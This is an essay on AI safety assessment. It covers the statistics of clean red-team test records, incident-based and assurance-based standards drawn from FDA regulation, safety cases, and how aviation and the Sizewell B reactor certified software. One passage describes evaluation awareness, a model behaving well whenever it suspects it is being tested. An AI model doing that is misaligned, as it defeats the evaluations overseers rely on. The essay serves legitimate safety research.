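# Should unverifiable correctness count as failure in AI safety assessments?

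## Two standards for missing evidence, and what a clean test record shows

A safety assessment is a judgement about whether a system is safe enough for a given use. Regulators have required them for aircraft, reactors and medicines for decades, and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now publish their own before a release. Assessment is difficult when nobody can show that a system is safe but nobody has seen it cause harm. Some assessors approve such a system, while others count the missing evidence against it.

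Suppose a language model refuses all 520 harmful requests in a test the size of AdvBench, a widely used public collection, but has a flaw that makes it give out working instructions for a nerve agent about once in 100,000 such requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the chance that a model with a flaw this rare passes a test of this size at 99.5%. If users then send a million similar requests, the model will give out the instructions about ten times. The test was run properly but was too small to find this failure, and the result would almost certainly have looked the same whether or not the model had the flaw.

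### Who has to prove what

Under an incident-based standard, a system passes unless someone has observed harm or a failure, so the model above passes. An assurance-based standard requires evidence that the system is safe enough. The model does not yet meet this standard, because 520 refusals give almost no evidence about whether it has a one-in-100,000 flaw.

American law contains both standards, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers both. The standard for new drugs is assurance-based. Under *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application), in the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA may reject a drug because tests show that it is unsafe, because the tests "do not show" that it is safe, or because there is too little information to tell. The standard for vitamins, herbs and other dietary supplements is close to the reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation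 of Dietary Supplements* (2014) explains that the FDA generally presumes supplements safe, cannot require safety tests before sale, and steps in when something goes wrong on the market. A company can sell an ingredient that was already in American supplements before October 15, 1994 without any safety evidence, if it has documents proving the date. According to the FDA, a company generally does not have to show the agency its safety evidence even after sales begin.

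Congress did this because it did not want the agency to slow the flow of safe products. The number of supplements on sale rose from 4,000 in 1994 to about 55,000 in 2009. But the Congressional Research Service also reports that the American public overwhelmingly believes the FDA checks supplements before they reach the shops. People therefore buy supplements thinking that a stricter standard applies.

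The two regimes differ in who bears the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence. The side that bears it loses if nobody supplies any. For drugs that is the company, as the court said in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*. For a supplement that may be harmful, it is the agency. One argument for putting the burden on AI developers is that they hold the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case at the International Court of Justice, where New Zealand objected to French testing. He reasoned that the party that creates a threat of irreversible damage may be the only one that knows much about it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also puts the burden on developers, but adds that governments will have to build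 the capacity to check what developers tell them.

Many AI companies test a model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards if they find any. *Taking control* (2023) objects that such policies "reverse the burden of proof", because development continues until a risk has appeared. That is a little harsh, since a test can detect a dangerous ability well before anyone is harmed. But the objection does hold when a developer treats a clean result as permission to proceed, because the developer is then applying an incident-based standard with a failed test in place of an accident.

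Under an assurance-based standard, the developer must show that the system is safe. In engineering this is usually done with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its worked sketch, the objective is to keep the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope covers who will have access and which safeguards are running. The argument must connect the evidence to the objective, and the reader starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. Test results alone are therefore not a safety case, because the developer must also explain why they imply a chance below one in ten million. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins,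 Habli and Morgan) defines a safety case in nearly the same words but calls the argument "defensible", which implies that others will challenge it.

That sketch uses an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers this kind of argument good enough for systems of low ability, but says that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the level at which a system would need stronger safeguards. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some engineers think safety cases in general create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

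Disputes about missing evidence often involve three similar-sounding statements. "This system is unsafe" is a claim about the system, and it is true or false regardless of what anyone knows. "Nobody has shown that this system is safe" is a claim about the evidence, which more work might change. "Nobody can show that this system is safe with present methods" is a claim about the state of the science. The American drug rule lists the first two as separate grounds for refusal. A drug company can nearly always run another trial, but AI developers may have no equivalent. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities. *Taking control* calls for a ban on large training runs that lack affirmative evidence of safety, but concedes that AI experts do not know how to produce such evidence.

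This matters because a refusal has different effects in each situation. If the evidence is merely missing, the developer can go and produce it. If no method exists for producing it, the project halts for an unknown time, until research finds a method, and that research may be nobody's job. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts this consequence. It holds that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before anyone trains them, but it keeps the strict standard and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

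Passing and refusing are not the only options. An assessor can score a gap in the evidence in four ways:

- Pass the system, as the FDA does with an old supplement ingredient.
- Refuse it, as the agency may do with an under-tested drug.
- Cap the credit it receives, so that the developer may claim what the evidence supports and nothing beyond it. For the 520 refusals, Kaur would allow the claim that the failure rate is probably below one in 174, and would object to a bare report that no harmful outputs occurred.
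- Permit it under conditions that limit the damage if the unknown turns out badly. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, staff review suspicious use, and the safety case lapses once later improvements to the model exceed a stated margin.

Conditions suit a staged release, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* expects a duty to demonstrate safety to push developers toward one. But caps and conditions are both easy to abuse. A cap has no effect unless the decision-maker reads it, and a condition protects people only if the safeguard works, which someone must also verify.

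### What a clean record is worth

A clean test record gives an upper bound on a system's failure rate. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n once n is above 30 or so, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact bound is 0.57%, or one in 174, after 520 clean trials, and 0.14% after 2,100. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter two-sided version, which is about 3.7/n.

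Medicine has long used this rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a drug-safety paper, describes how regulators expect companies to apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. The paper also notes that the rule can, oddly, assign an unseen side effect a higher frequency than it really has. That is acceptable as long as everyone remembers that 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. If a trial is small, the upper limit will be high even for a harmless drug. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that it also matters how hard the investigators looked for side effects, which no formula can show.

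The floor stays at zero no matter how many trials are clean, and a small change can end a run of clean results. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to a single prompt at two settings of "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

Read in the other direction, the same formula gives the chance that a flawed system slips through. The figures below are Kaur's.

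| True failure rate | Clean in 520 trials | Clean in 2,100 | Clean in 10,000 | Clean in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. That is plenty for detecting failures that occur once in a hundred tries, but close to useless for those in the bottom two rows.

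A 95% bound describes how surprising the record would be if the system were bad, not a 95% chance that the system is fine. To form a belief about the system from the record, an assessor has to compare two hypotheses, and Kaur does this with a likelihood ratio. Let p1 be the failure rate of a system with elevated risk and p0 the rate of an acceptable one. A clean record over n trials multiplies the odds of elevated risk by [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n. A ratio of 1 means that the record provides no evidence, and each halving of the odds counts as one bit.

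If a model's failure rate is either 1%, which counts as elevated risk, or 0.5%, a clean record on 520 prompts provides 3.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate. An assessor who began at even odds would then put the probability of elevated risk at 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record provides 0.375 bits and lowers that probability from 50% to about 44%. If they are 1 in 100,000 and half that, it provides 0.004 bits.

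Kaur calls the most that a single result can move belief, on a fixed testing budget, its evidential ceiling. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, and elevated risk again meaning twice the acceptable rate, even a perfect score cannot halve the odds of elevated risk for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. This threshold depends on the comparison, and would fall by half, to about 0.7 in 100,000, if the acceptable system never failed. Even then, a test of 520 prompts would be too small to halve the odds at rates this low.

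One harmful answer among 520 provides almost a full bit of evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 over half that rate, some 266 times as much as a clean record provides for the lower rate. The incident-based standard is therefore right to treat incidents as evidence, but wrong to treat their absence as reassuring when failures are rare. Kaur also firmly rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, because for harms at around 1%, 458 clean prompts cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold.

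Testers can also get more evidence by using a test whose results differ more between dangerous and safe models. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of skilled attackers breaks dangerous models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. If that team tries once and fails, the failure provides 3.2 bits of evidence, about as much as 4,400 ordinary prompts would at a 0.1% harm rate. If the team instead breaks acceptable models 85% of the time, five failed attempts provide less evidence than that single one. To know which situation they are in, testers need a positive control, a model that they know has the dangerous ability, to see how often their method finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the results.

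This arithmetic rests on assumptions that real tests don't fully meet, including that prompts are independent. Test writers produce groups of similar prompts from templates and paraphrases, and a model that refuses one prompt in a group will probably refuse the others. With groups of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within them, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 150 independent ones. Reports often leave out what a reader would need to correct for this. In its document on Claude 2, Anthropic wrote that the model had given a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. Users receive individual responses, but the share of responses that were harmful can't be calculated from the published figures, which give only the share of prompts that produced one.

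Another assumption is that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Regardless of these findings, a clean record bounds the failure rate only on the kind of input tested. It places no bound on the failure rate in use unless there is some reason to link the test inputs to those the system will receive.

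The arithmetic also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. That is true of drugs and brake pads, but it may not be true of a language model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it may be under test. If such a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, extra trials stop helping, because even a thousand clean answers show only how it behaves under that suspicion.

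In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give a procedure for ruling out a dangerous ability with the same statistics. The evaluator chooses a threshold rate p0, runs independent trials, counts how often the model succeeds at the dangerous task, and checks whether the result supports concluding that the true rate is below p0. "Absent" therefore means "rarer than p0". For a threshold of one in 1,000, this takes about 3,000 trials if the model never succeeds, by the rule of three, and about 4,700 if it succeeds once.

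Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the ability is absent, this saves up to 40% of the trials on average. An evaluator who clears many abilities at once needs a correction, because each one is another chance to clear something wrongly. For ten abilities, the simplest correction turns 3/n into about 5.3/n. When they applied their tests to published evaluations, several widely cited findings that a model lacked an ability had too few trials for the thresholds that their own policy claims implied.

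Small tests can also lead assessors to reject good systems. Suppose a model's true rate is one in 2,000, half the threshold of one in 1,000. It has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials with no successes, so an assessor who requires a perfect score will reject it nearly four times out of five. A longer test that allows a few successes would reduce this problem, but it costs more.

No number of clean trials proves that a model couldn't do something if people tried harder or differently. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes this point about capability tests in general. Completing a task proves that a model can do at least that much, but doesn't show how much more it could do.

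Some researchers are trying, with good reason, to get past the limits of counting. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) observes that, at the scale on which people use these models, events nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, even when it did not produce one, and extrapolates from the worst ten. It uses 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, and for misuse, 86% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a test of predicting the single most dangerous query, the method's estimate was too low about a third of the time.

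Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate even lower probabilities in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces the feared output far more often, sample from the copy, and then reweight each sample by how likely the original model was to produce it. On events with known probabilities as low as one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain counting for the rarest group. Kaur had said that better scaling for rare harms would move the boundary, and this is a real step towards it. So far, though, the work covers only two small models and one fixed prompt at a time. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and it can only estimate the probability of failures that researchers have specified in advance.

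### When release pays

The decision to release a system depends on the possible benefits and losses as well as the evidence. Suppose release brings a benefit B if the system is safe and a loss H if it is not, and holding it back brings neither. If q is the probability that the system is unsafe, the expected value of release is (1 − q)B − qH, which is positive only when q is below B/(B + H). Kaur derives the same rule using odds, with the loss from an unnecessary delay in place of B.

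In a mild case, an online shop wants a model to write its product descriptions. A good model is worth $100,000 to the shop. A careless one, which makes false claims that staff must correct and customers complain about, costs it $400,000. The shop should release the model only if the chance that it is careless is below a threshold of 100,000/500,000, or 20%. If the shop puts that chance at 10%, it should release the model without any test, for an average gain of $50,000. If it puts the chance at 50%, it should not release the model untested. But if a careless model has a 1% error rate and a good one has half that, an ordinary-sized test of 520 trials with no errors would lower the 50% to 7%, and the shop should release the model.

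Now suppose the feared failure is help with a weapon that could kill a great many people, and that the benefit is $1 billion and the loss $10 trillion. The threshold for release drops to about a one in 10,000 chance that the model is unsafe. An assessor who puts that chance at 1% faces an average loss of about $99 billion from release. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of one in 100,000, and "safe" means half that, the 520 clean trials lower the assessor's estimate from 1% to 0.997%. Getting below the threshold by testing alone would take more than 900,000 independent clean trials. A colleague who started with an estimate of one in 100,000 would release the model with or without the test. Both decisions depend on the stakes and the assessors' initial estimates, and the test changes neither.

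The choice of standard therefore matters a great deal when evidence is thin. Under an incident-based standard, assessors in effect start with a risk estimate below the threshold and raise it if they see evidence of danger. Under an assurance-based standard, they start above the threshold and lower the estimate if they see evidence of safety. Strong evidence would lead to the same conclusion under either standard, but weak evidence leaves the estimate near where it started. Whoever chooses the starting estimate then in effect chooses the outcome, so a developer who stands to gain B is poorly placed to make that choice. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set the acceptable level of risk and developers prove that they are below it.

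Under the same rule, conditions on a release can make it acceptable by limiting the worst loss. If restricted access and monitoring held the worst loss in the weapon example to $50 billion, with the benefit unchanged, the threshold would rise to about 2%, and the assessor whose estimate is 1% could release. The assessor would need separate evidence that the restrictions hold the loss to that level. A larger benefit also raises the threshold, and the drug rule provides for this kind of case. When a drug treats a life-threatening or severely debilitating illness, the Code of Federal Regulations has the FDA apply its safety grounds, including insufficient information, under separate considerations.

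The formula understates the case for caution because it treats refusal as final. A developer who is refused can come back next year with better tests, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet. Waiting therefore has value wherever it might produce evidence, and how much depends on whether anyone yet knows how to obtain that evidence.

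## Software in airliners and at the Sizewell B reactor

For decades, regulators have let computers help fly airliners and shut down reactors, although nobody could show by testing that the software was as reliable as the safety targets required. The tests would have taken longer than recorded history. Aviation authorities instead accepted evidence about how engineers had developed the software. The British nuclear regulator wanted similar evidence for Sizewell B, a power station in Suffolk. It also limited the reliability that the operator could claim for the software, and a second system without computers provided the rest of the required reliability.

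### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target in civil aviation is that a large airliner should have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a critical system that just meets this target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in the fleet. An airliner has many critical systems, so the target is less extreme than it sounds. American guidance at the time excluded software faults from the target. Littlewood and Strigini object that if the figure comes from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it must cover failures from every cause.

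Engineers can give software a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. A flawed program fails only when it receives inputs that trigger the flaw. Those inputs arrive unpredictably in flight, so engineers can treat the failures as random events.

The direct way to measure the failure rate is to run the system and wait for it to fail, but a billion hours is about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli used a target ten times as strict, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one every ten billion hours on average.

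| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would still be very weak evidence about the failure rate, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. Relying on a failure-free record is no more practical, since by the 3/n bound it would take three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours.

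Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). The software therefore always has a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of running another billion without one is about one in a million. An observer who can test the software for only 1,000 hours, and wants to conclude that it has even odds of running a million without failing, has to more or less believe that from the start.

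Engineers hoped to shorten the wait by finding bugs, fixing them and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

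Engineers also hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 inputs, they would fail together once in ten billion. In experiments, this approach reduced failures, but by much less than that, partly because different teams made mistakes on the same hard inputs.

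Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 16 days of testing to meet their target. This doesn't help aircraft designers, because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, but it matters a good deal for reactors.

### What DO-178C requires instead

DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, lists objectives that developers must meet, but doesn't set a failure rate. The number of objectives rises with the severity of the consequences of failure. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) lists 71 objectives at Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D.

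The objectives cover the whole development process. Engineers write down what the software must do, refine this into detailed requirements, and review each stage against the one before. They trace the code to the requirements and the requirements to tests, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the code raises the ground spoilers only when the wheels are turning and the throttles are at idle, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes the result.

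None of this measures how often the software fails in use. In much of the work, people and tools examine documents and code without running the software. Rushby and colleagues add that nobody expects the final checks to find faults, and that finding some would cast serious doubt on the development process. The evidence is therefore about that process, and assessors infer the software's reliability from it.

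The standard's drafters chose this route because they couldn't find a better one. Littlewood and Strigini report that the committee behind DO-178A, a 1985 predecessor, tried to write numerical requirements for software errors but gave up because no method of the time produced figures it could trust enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a later standard that declines to give guidance on reliability prediction for much the same reason. In their 1993 reading, Littlewood and Strigini said the authorities required a very low failure probability, accepted that nobody could prove it, and adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification".

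### From probable perfection to safe flights

If the objectives don't measure a failure rate, it is hard to say why meeting 71 of them should justify more trust than meeting 26. One possible answer is that more checking leaves fewer faults. Rushby and colleagues prefer to say that it justifies more confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. They show how this confidence, combined with experience in service, could support a prediction about future flights.

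Let p be the probability that the software has no faults that could cause a catastrophe. If it does have such faults, let f be the chance that it fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^n.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. If the assurance work justifies 99% confidence that the software is free of these faults, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never fail, however many flights the fleet makes. Confidence that the software has no faults can come from examining it, which avoids the billions of hours of testing needed to show that a system fails only once in a billion hours.

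In the remaining 1% case, the software is faulty and might fail in its first week. A clean service record helps here, because software that fails often would probably have failed already. Nobody knows f, but an assessor can calculate the prediction for its worst possible value. If the assessor is 90% confident that the software is free of dangerous faults, and the fleet has completed some number of flights without a failure, the chance that the same number of further flights will also be clean is at least 97.4%. For ten times as many further flights, it is at least 92.7%, still a little above the 90% floor.

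An aircraft type might make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, and the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million by 2014. A new type makes perhaps 1,000 test flights before approval, far too few to support confidence in its whole lifetime. But Rushby and colleagues point out that the authorities need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

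They call this the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in industries such as aviation. The explanation is good, but they offer it as a hypothesis, and its weak point is the probability p. To estimate p, they propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw, or counting how many such systems have never failed that way.

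Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for track records, if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 99% requires 98 successes in a row, and each one takes years of heavy use to confirm. The projects must also be similar, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

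The early passengers also bear more of the risk than later ones, since their flights provide the record. When engineers change the software, part of that record comes from an earlier version. A bad fix can make a system far less reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long period of operation without a failure.

### Sizewell B and the limit on what software may claim

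Sizewell B, which began supplying electricity in 1995, was the first British reactor to rely on computers for its main protection system. The computers monitor signals such as coolant temperature and neutron flux. If enough channels show that a signal has crossed its limit, the system drops the control rods to stop the reaction and activates pumps and valves to limit the damage.

In *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, an engineer's account from the mid-1990s, Welbourne explains how reliable such protection must be. Many regulators want radioactive releases to occur less than about once in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year, so protection against them must fail less than once in ten million demands.

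The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the regulator at the time, put the burden of proof on the operator, Nuclear Electric. A minister told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, *Sizewell B*) that the inspectorate would not consent to the software's use until the company had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing.

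The inspectorate's successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still uses a version of this approach. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for inspectors that draws on the Sizewell B experience, divides the evidence into two parts. "Production excellence" means the developer followed best current practice from specification to commissioning. "Confidence building" means people unconnected with the supplier examine the finished product, preferably with different methods. The examiners should control their own budget and be able to report to the operator's main board.

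If the independent team finds a significant number of errors, the operator must correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected software is fit for use. This rule is sensible because a bug that the developer's own checks missed suggests that those checks missed others.

At Sizewell B, assessors reviewed the documents and code, analysed the code with software tools, and checked that the program installed in the machines matched the source code that reviewers had read. They also tested the program with randomly generated simulations of plant faults. Welbourne quotes 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines of code, or 400 lines per person per year.

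Even after all this work, the regulator limited how reliable the operator could claim the software was. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines, in draft in 1991, never allowed anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) keeps that limit for any single computer-based safety system. Without a robust justification, the operator may claim only that the system works on about seven demands in ten. ONR accepts that better techniques might one day justify a figure below one in 10,000.

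The limit is close to what testing can check. According to ONR's 2023 guide, showing a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. A reactor that needed protection ten times a year would take 4,600 years to provide that many tests, but a simulator can run them much faster. This is the exception that Butler and Finelli found, and it applies because a protection system acts rarely, unlike flight controls, which act all the time. The simulated emergencies still have to resemble real ones, and ONR treats such tests as support for the engineering evidence, not a replacement.

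One in 10,000 is a thousand times worse than one in ten million. Sizewell B closed that gap with a secondary protection system made of simple, non-computerised hardware. ONR's 2008 guide gives typical figures of one failure in 1,000 demands for the computer system and one in 10,000 for the hardware system. If the two fail independently, they fail together once in ten million demands, which meets the requirement.

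Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems don't tend to fail on the same demands. This is more plausible for a computer and a simple electrical device than for two computers, because the programmers of both computers may have misunderstood the same requirement. The 2008 guide describes the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question despite significant research. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official British study group, calls claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" when they rest on complete independence between different software systems.

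Other countries were more willing to make such claims. The figures below for Canada and France are what Welbourne understood the operators to claim. The last column assumes independence.

| Plant | Main system | Second system | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B, Britain | Computer, 1 in 1,000 | Simple hardware, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Darlington, Canada | Computer, 1 in 10,000 | Different computer, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
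| 1,300-megawatt reactors, France | Computer, 1 in 10,000 | Different computer, 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |

Darlington has the best figure in the table but arguably the weakest support for it. When the work was well advanced, the Canadian regulator applied a stricter standard and required much more analysis. The new evidence included about 10,000 successful simulated shutdowns. By the 3/n bound, that many clean tests support a claim of about one failure in 3,300 demands, not one in 10,000, and they provide little evidence about whether two computer systems would fail together.

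The British arrangement also had a gap. According to Hansard (1989), the computer system was designed to protect against all faults, but the secondary system only against the "less unlikely" ones. The plant therefore depended on the software alone for the rarest faults. This can still meet the target. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 years and the software fails to respond once in 1,000 demands, a release is expected once in a million years. But this calculation is reliable only if someone has correctly estimated how rare the fault is.

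The Independent quoted one outside expert, Brian Wichmann, the acting chairman of a group on safety-critical software, who asked whether anyone could rely on 100,000 lines of code and called the position unsatisfactory. Nuclear Electric's Roy White replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. White's argument was more convincing for the common faults, because the safety case allowed for software that was far from perfect and an undiscovered bug would not by itself have defeated it. Wichmann's concern was more serious for the rare faults, where no second system could take over if the software failed.

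This arrangement is hard to copy in an airliner. A reactor's backup only has to detect an emergency and stop the reaction, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must take over continuous control. Computers also add functions that older controls lacked, such as protection against some pilot errors, and a simple backup might not provide them.

### Whether process evidence proves anything

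Nobody has much direct evidence that the process requirements work. Rushby and colleagues concede that no one can evaluate such standards by counting the faults or failures they prevent, because good software should show hardly any of either. The coverage tests required at Level A are very expensive, and critics have questioned whether they are worth the money. The 1998 study group concluded that meeting the standards of the day could not by itself show that a system was fit for its purpose. A developer could spend years collecting evidence that had little to do with safety.

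The usual reply is that the method has worked. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, says that the large volume of safety-critical software in use shows the value of process-based development. The study group also found that computers had been successful in safety-critical work, but warned that the record was far too short to show that any of the systems was free of dangerous faults.

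The A320 figures show roughly how much the reply can establish. If none of the 62 million flights ended in a catastrophe caused by software, the 3/n bound puts the rate below about one in 21 million flights, or one in about 41 million hours at two hours a flight. That is impressive, but still about 24 times the target rate of one in a billion hours. The record makes it very unlikely that the software is bad, but doesn't show that it meets the target.

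A good record also can't show which of the 71 objectives matter. Airliners have skilled pilots, redundant equipment, and authorities who can ground a fleet after an accident, and any of these may partly explain the record. To separate their effects, someone would have to compare similar aircraft whose software came from different processes, and nobody will build dangerous airliners to make that comparison.

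The service record includes failures that the software process was unlikely to catch. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software pushed the nose down in response to wrong readings from a single sensor. The software did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong. The 1998 study group had warned that errors in requirements generally have the most serious effects. In the formula of Rushby and colleagues, p must also cover such faults, and checking code against its requirements provides no evidence about them.

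Ashmore identifies another problem with having no failure rate. Engineers estimate the risk of an accident by combining the failure rates of the parts, so they need a number for the software, and they commonly enter an implausibly low one, such as 10⁻³¹. In Ashmore's example, an accident happens if the software and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails. The backup fails once in 100 times and the third part once in 100,000. With 10⁻³¹ for the software, the third part appears to cause nearly all the risk, so engineers would try to improve that. If the evidence supports only one in 100 for the software, the probability that it and the backup both fail is one in 10,000. That is ten times the probability that the third part fails, so the engineers would have been improving the wrong part.

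Entering 10⁻³¹ treats missing evidence as evidence of near-perfection. The British limit avoids this mistake by giving the software a pessimistic number, so designers must find the rest of the reliability elsewhere. On this point the nuclear method is clearly better than the aviation one, but it requires a second system simple enough to trust.

Ashmore also shows that exhaustive testing is feasible for some small programs. With a test rig that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core, a 32-core machine could try every possible input to a simple control algorithm within a day. For such a program, engineers can replace the process argument with a direct check, provided that their method of judging each answer is correct.

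### Machine-learned components

Aviation regulators are now cautiously extending the process approach to components that learn from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them, and in November 2025 it opened consultation on its first detailed proposals for AI rules. Its approach adds "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the training data, the training process and the model's performance on data not used in training. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes models that developers freeze before approval from models that continue to learn in service, which are harder to assess because they may change after approval.

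Several parts of the older method don't carry over to neural networks. In conventional software, a reviewer can point to a line of code and ask which requirement it serves. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numbers, and usually no single number corresponds to a requirement. Reviewers can still trace the code that runs the network, but this code is short and reveals almost nothing about what the network will do. Test coverage is also a weak check, because a simple network performs the same sequence of calculations on every input, so one test can exercise all of its code and reveal very little about its behaviour.

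The argument from fault-freeness is weakened most, because it needs a substantial probability that the component has no dangerous faults, and a learned image classifier will almost certainly misread some images. If that probability is zero, the first term of the formula disappears and only (1 − f)^n remains. With a failure chance of one in a million per flight, the chance of ten million flights without a failure is about one in 22,000. The assessor then has to measure a failure rate after all, which requires the waiting times that Butler and Finelli calculated.

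Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, accept this and try to estimate the rate more efficiently. Their method divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates how often each region will come up in use and how often the model makes mistakes within it, and combines the two into a probability of error on a random input. The error rate within each region matters because a tiny change to an image can change a network's answer, so one correct answer is weak evidence about similar inputs. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

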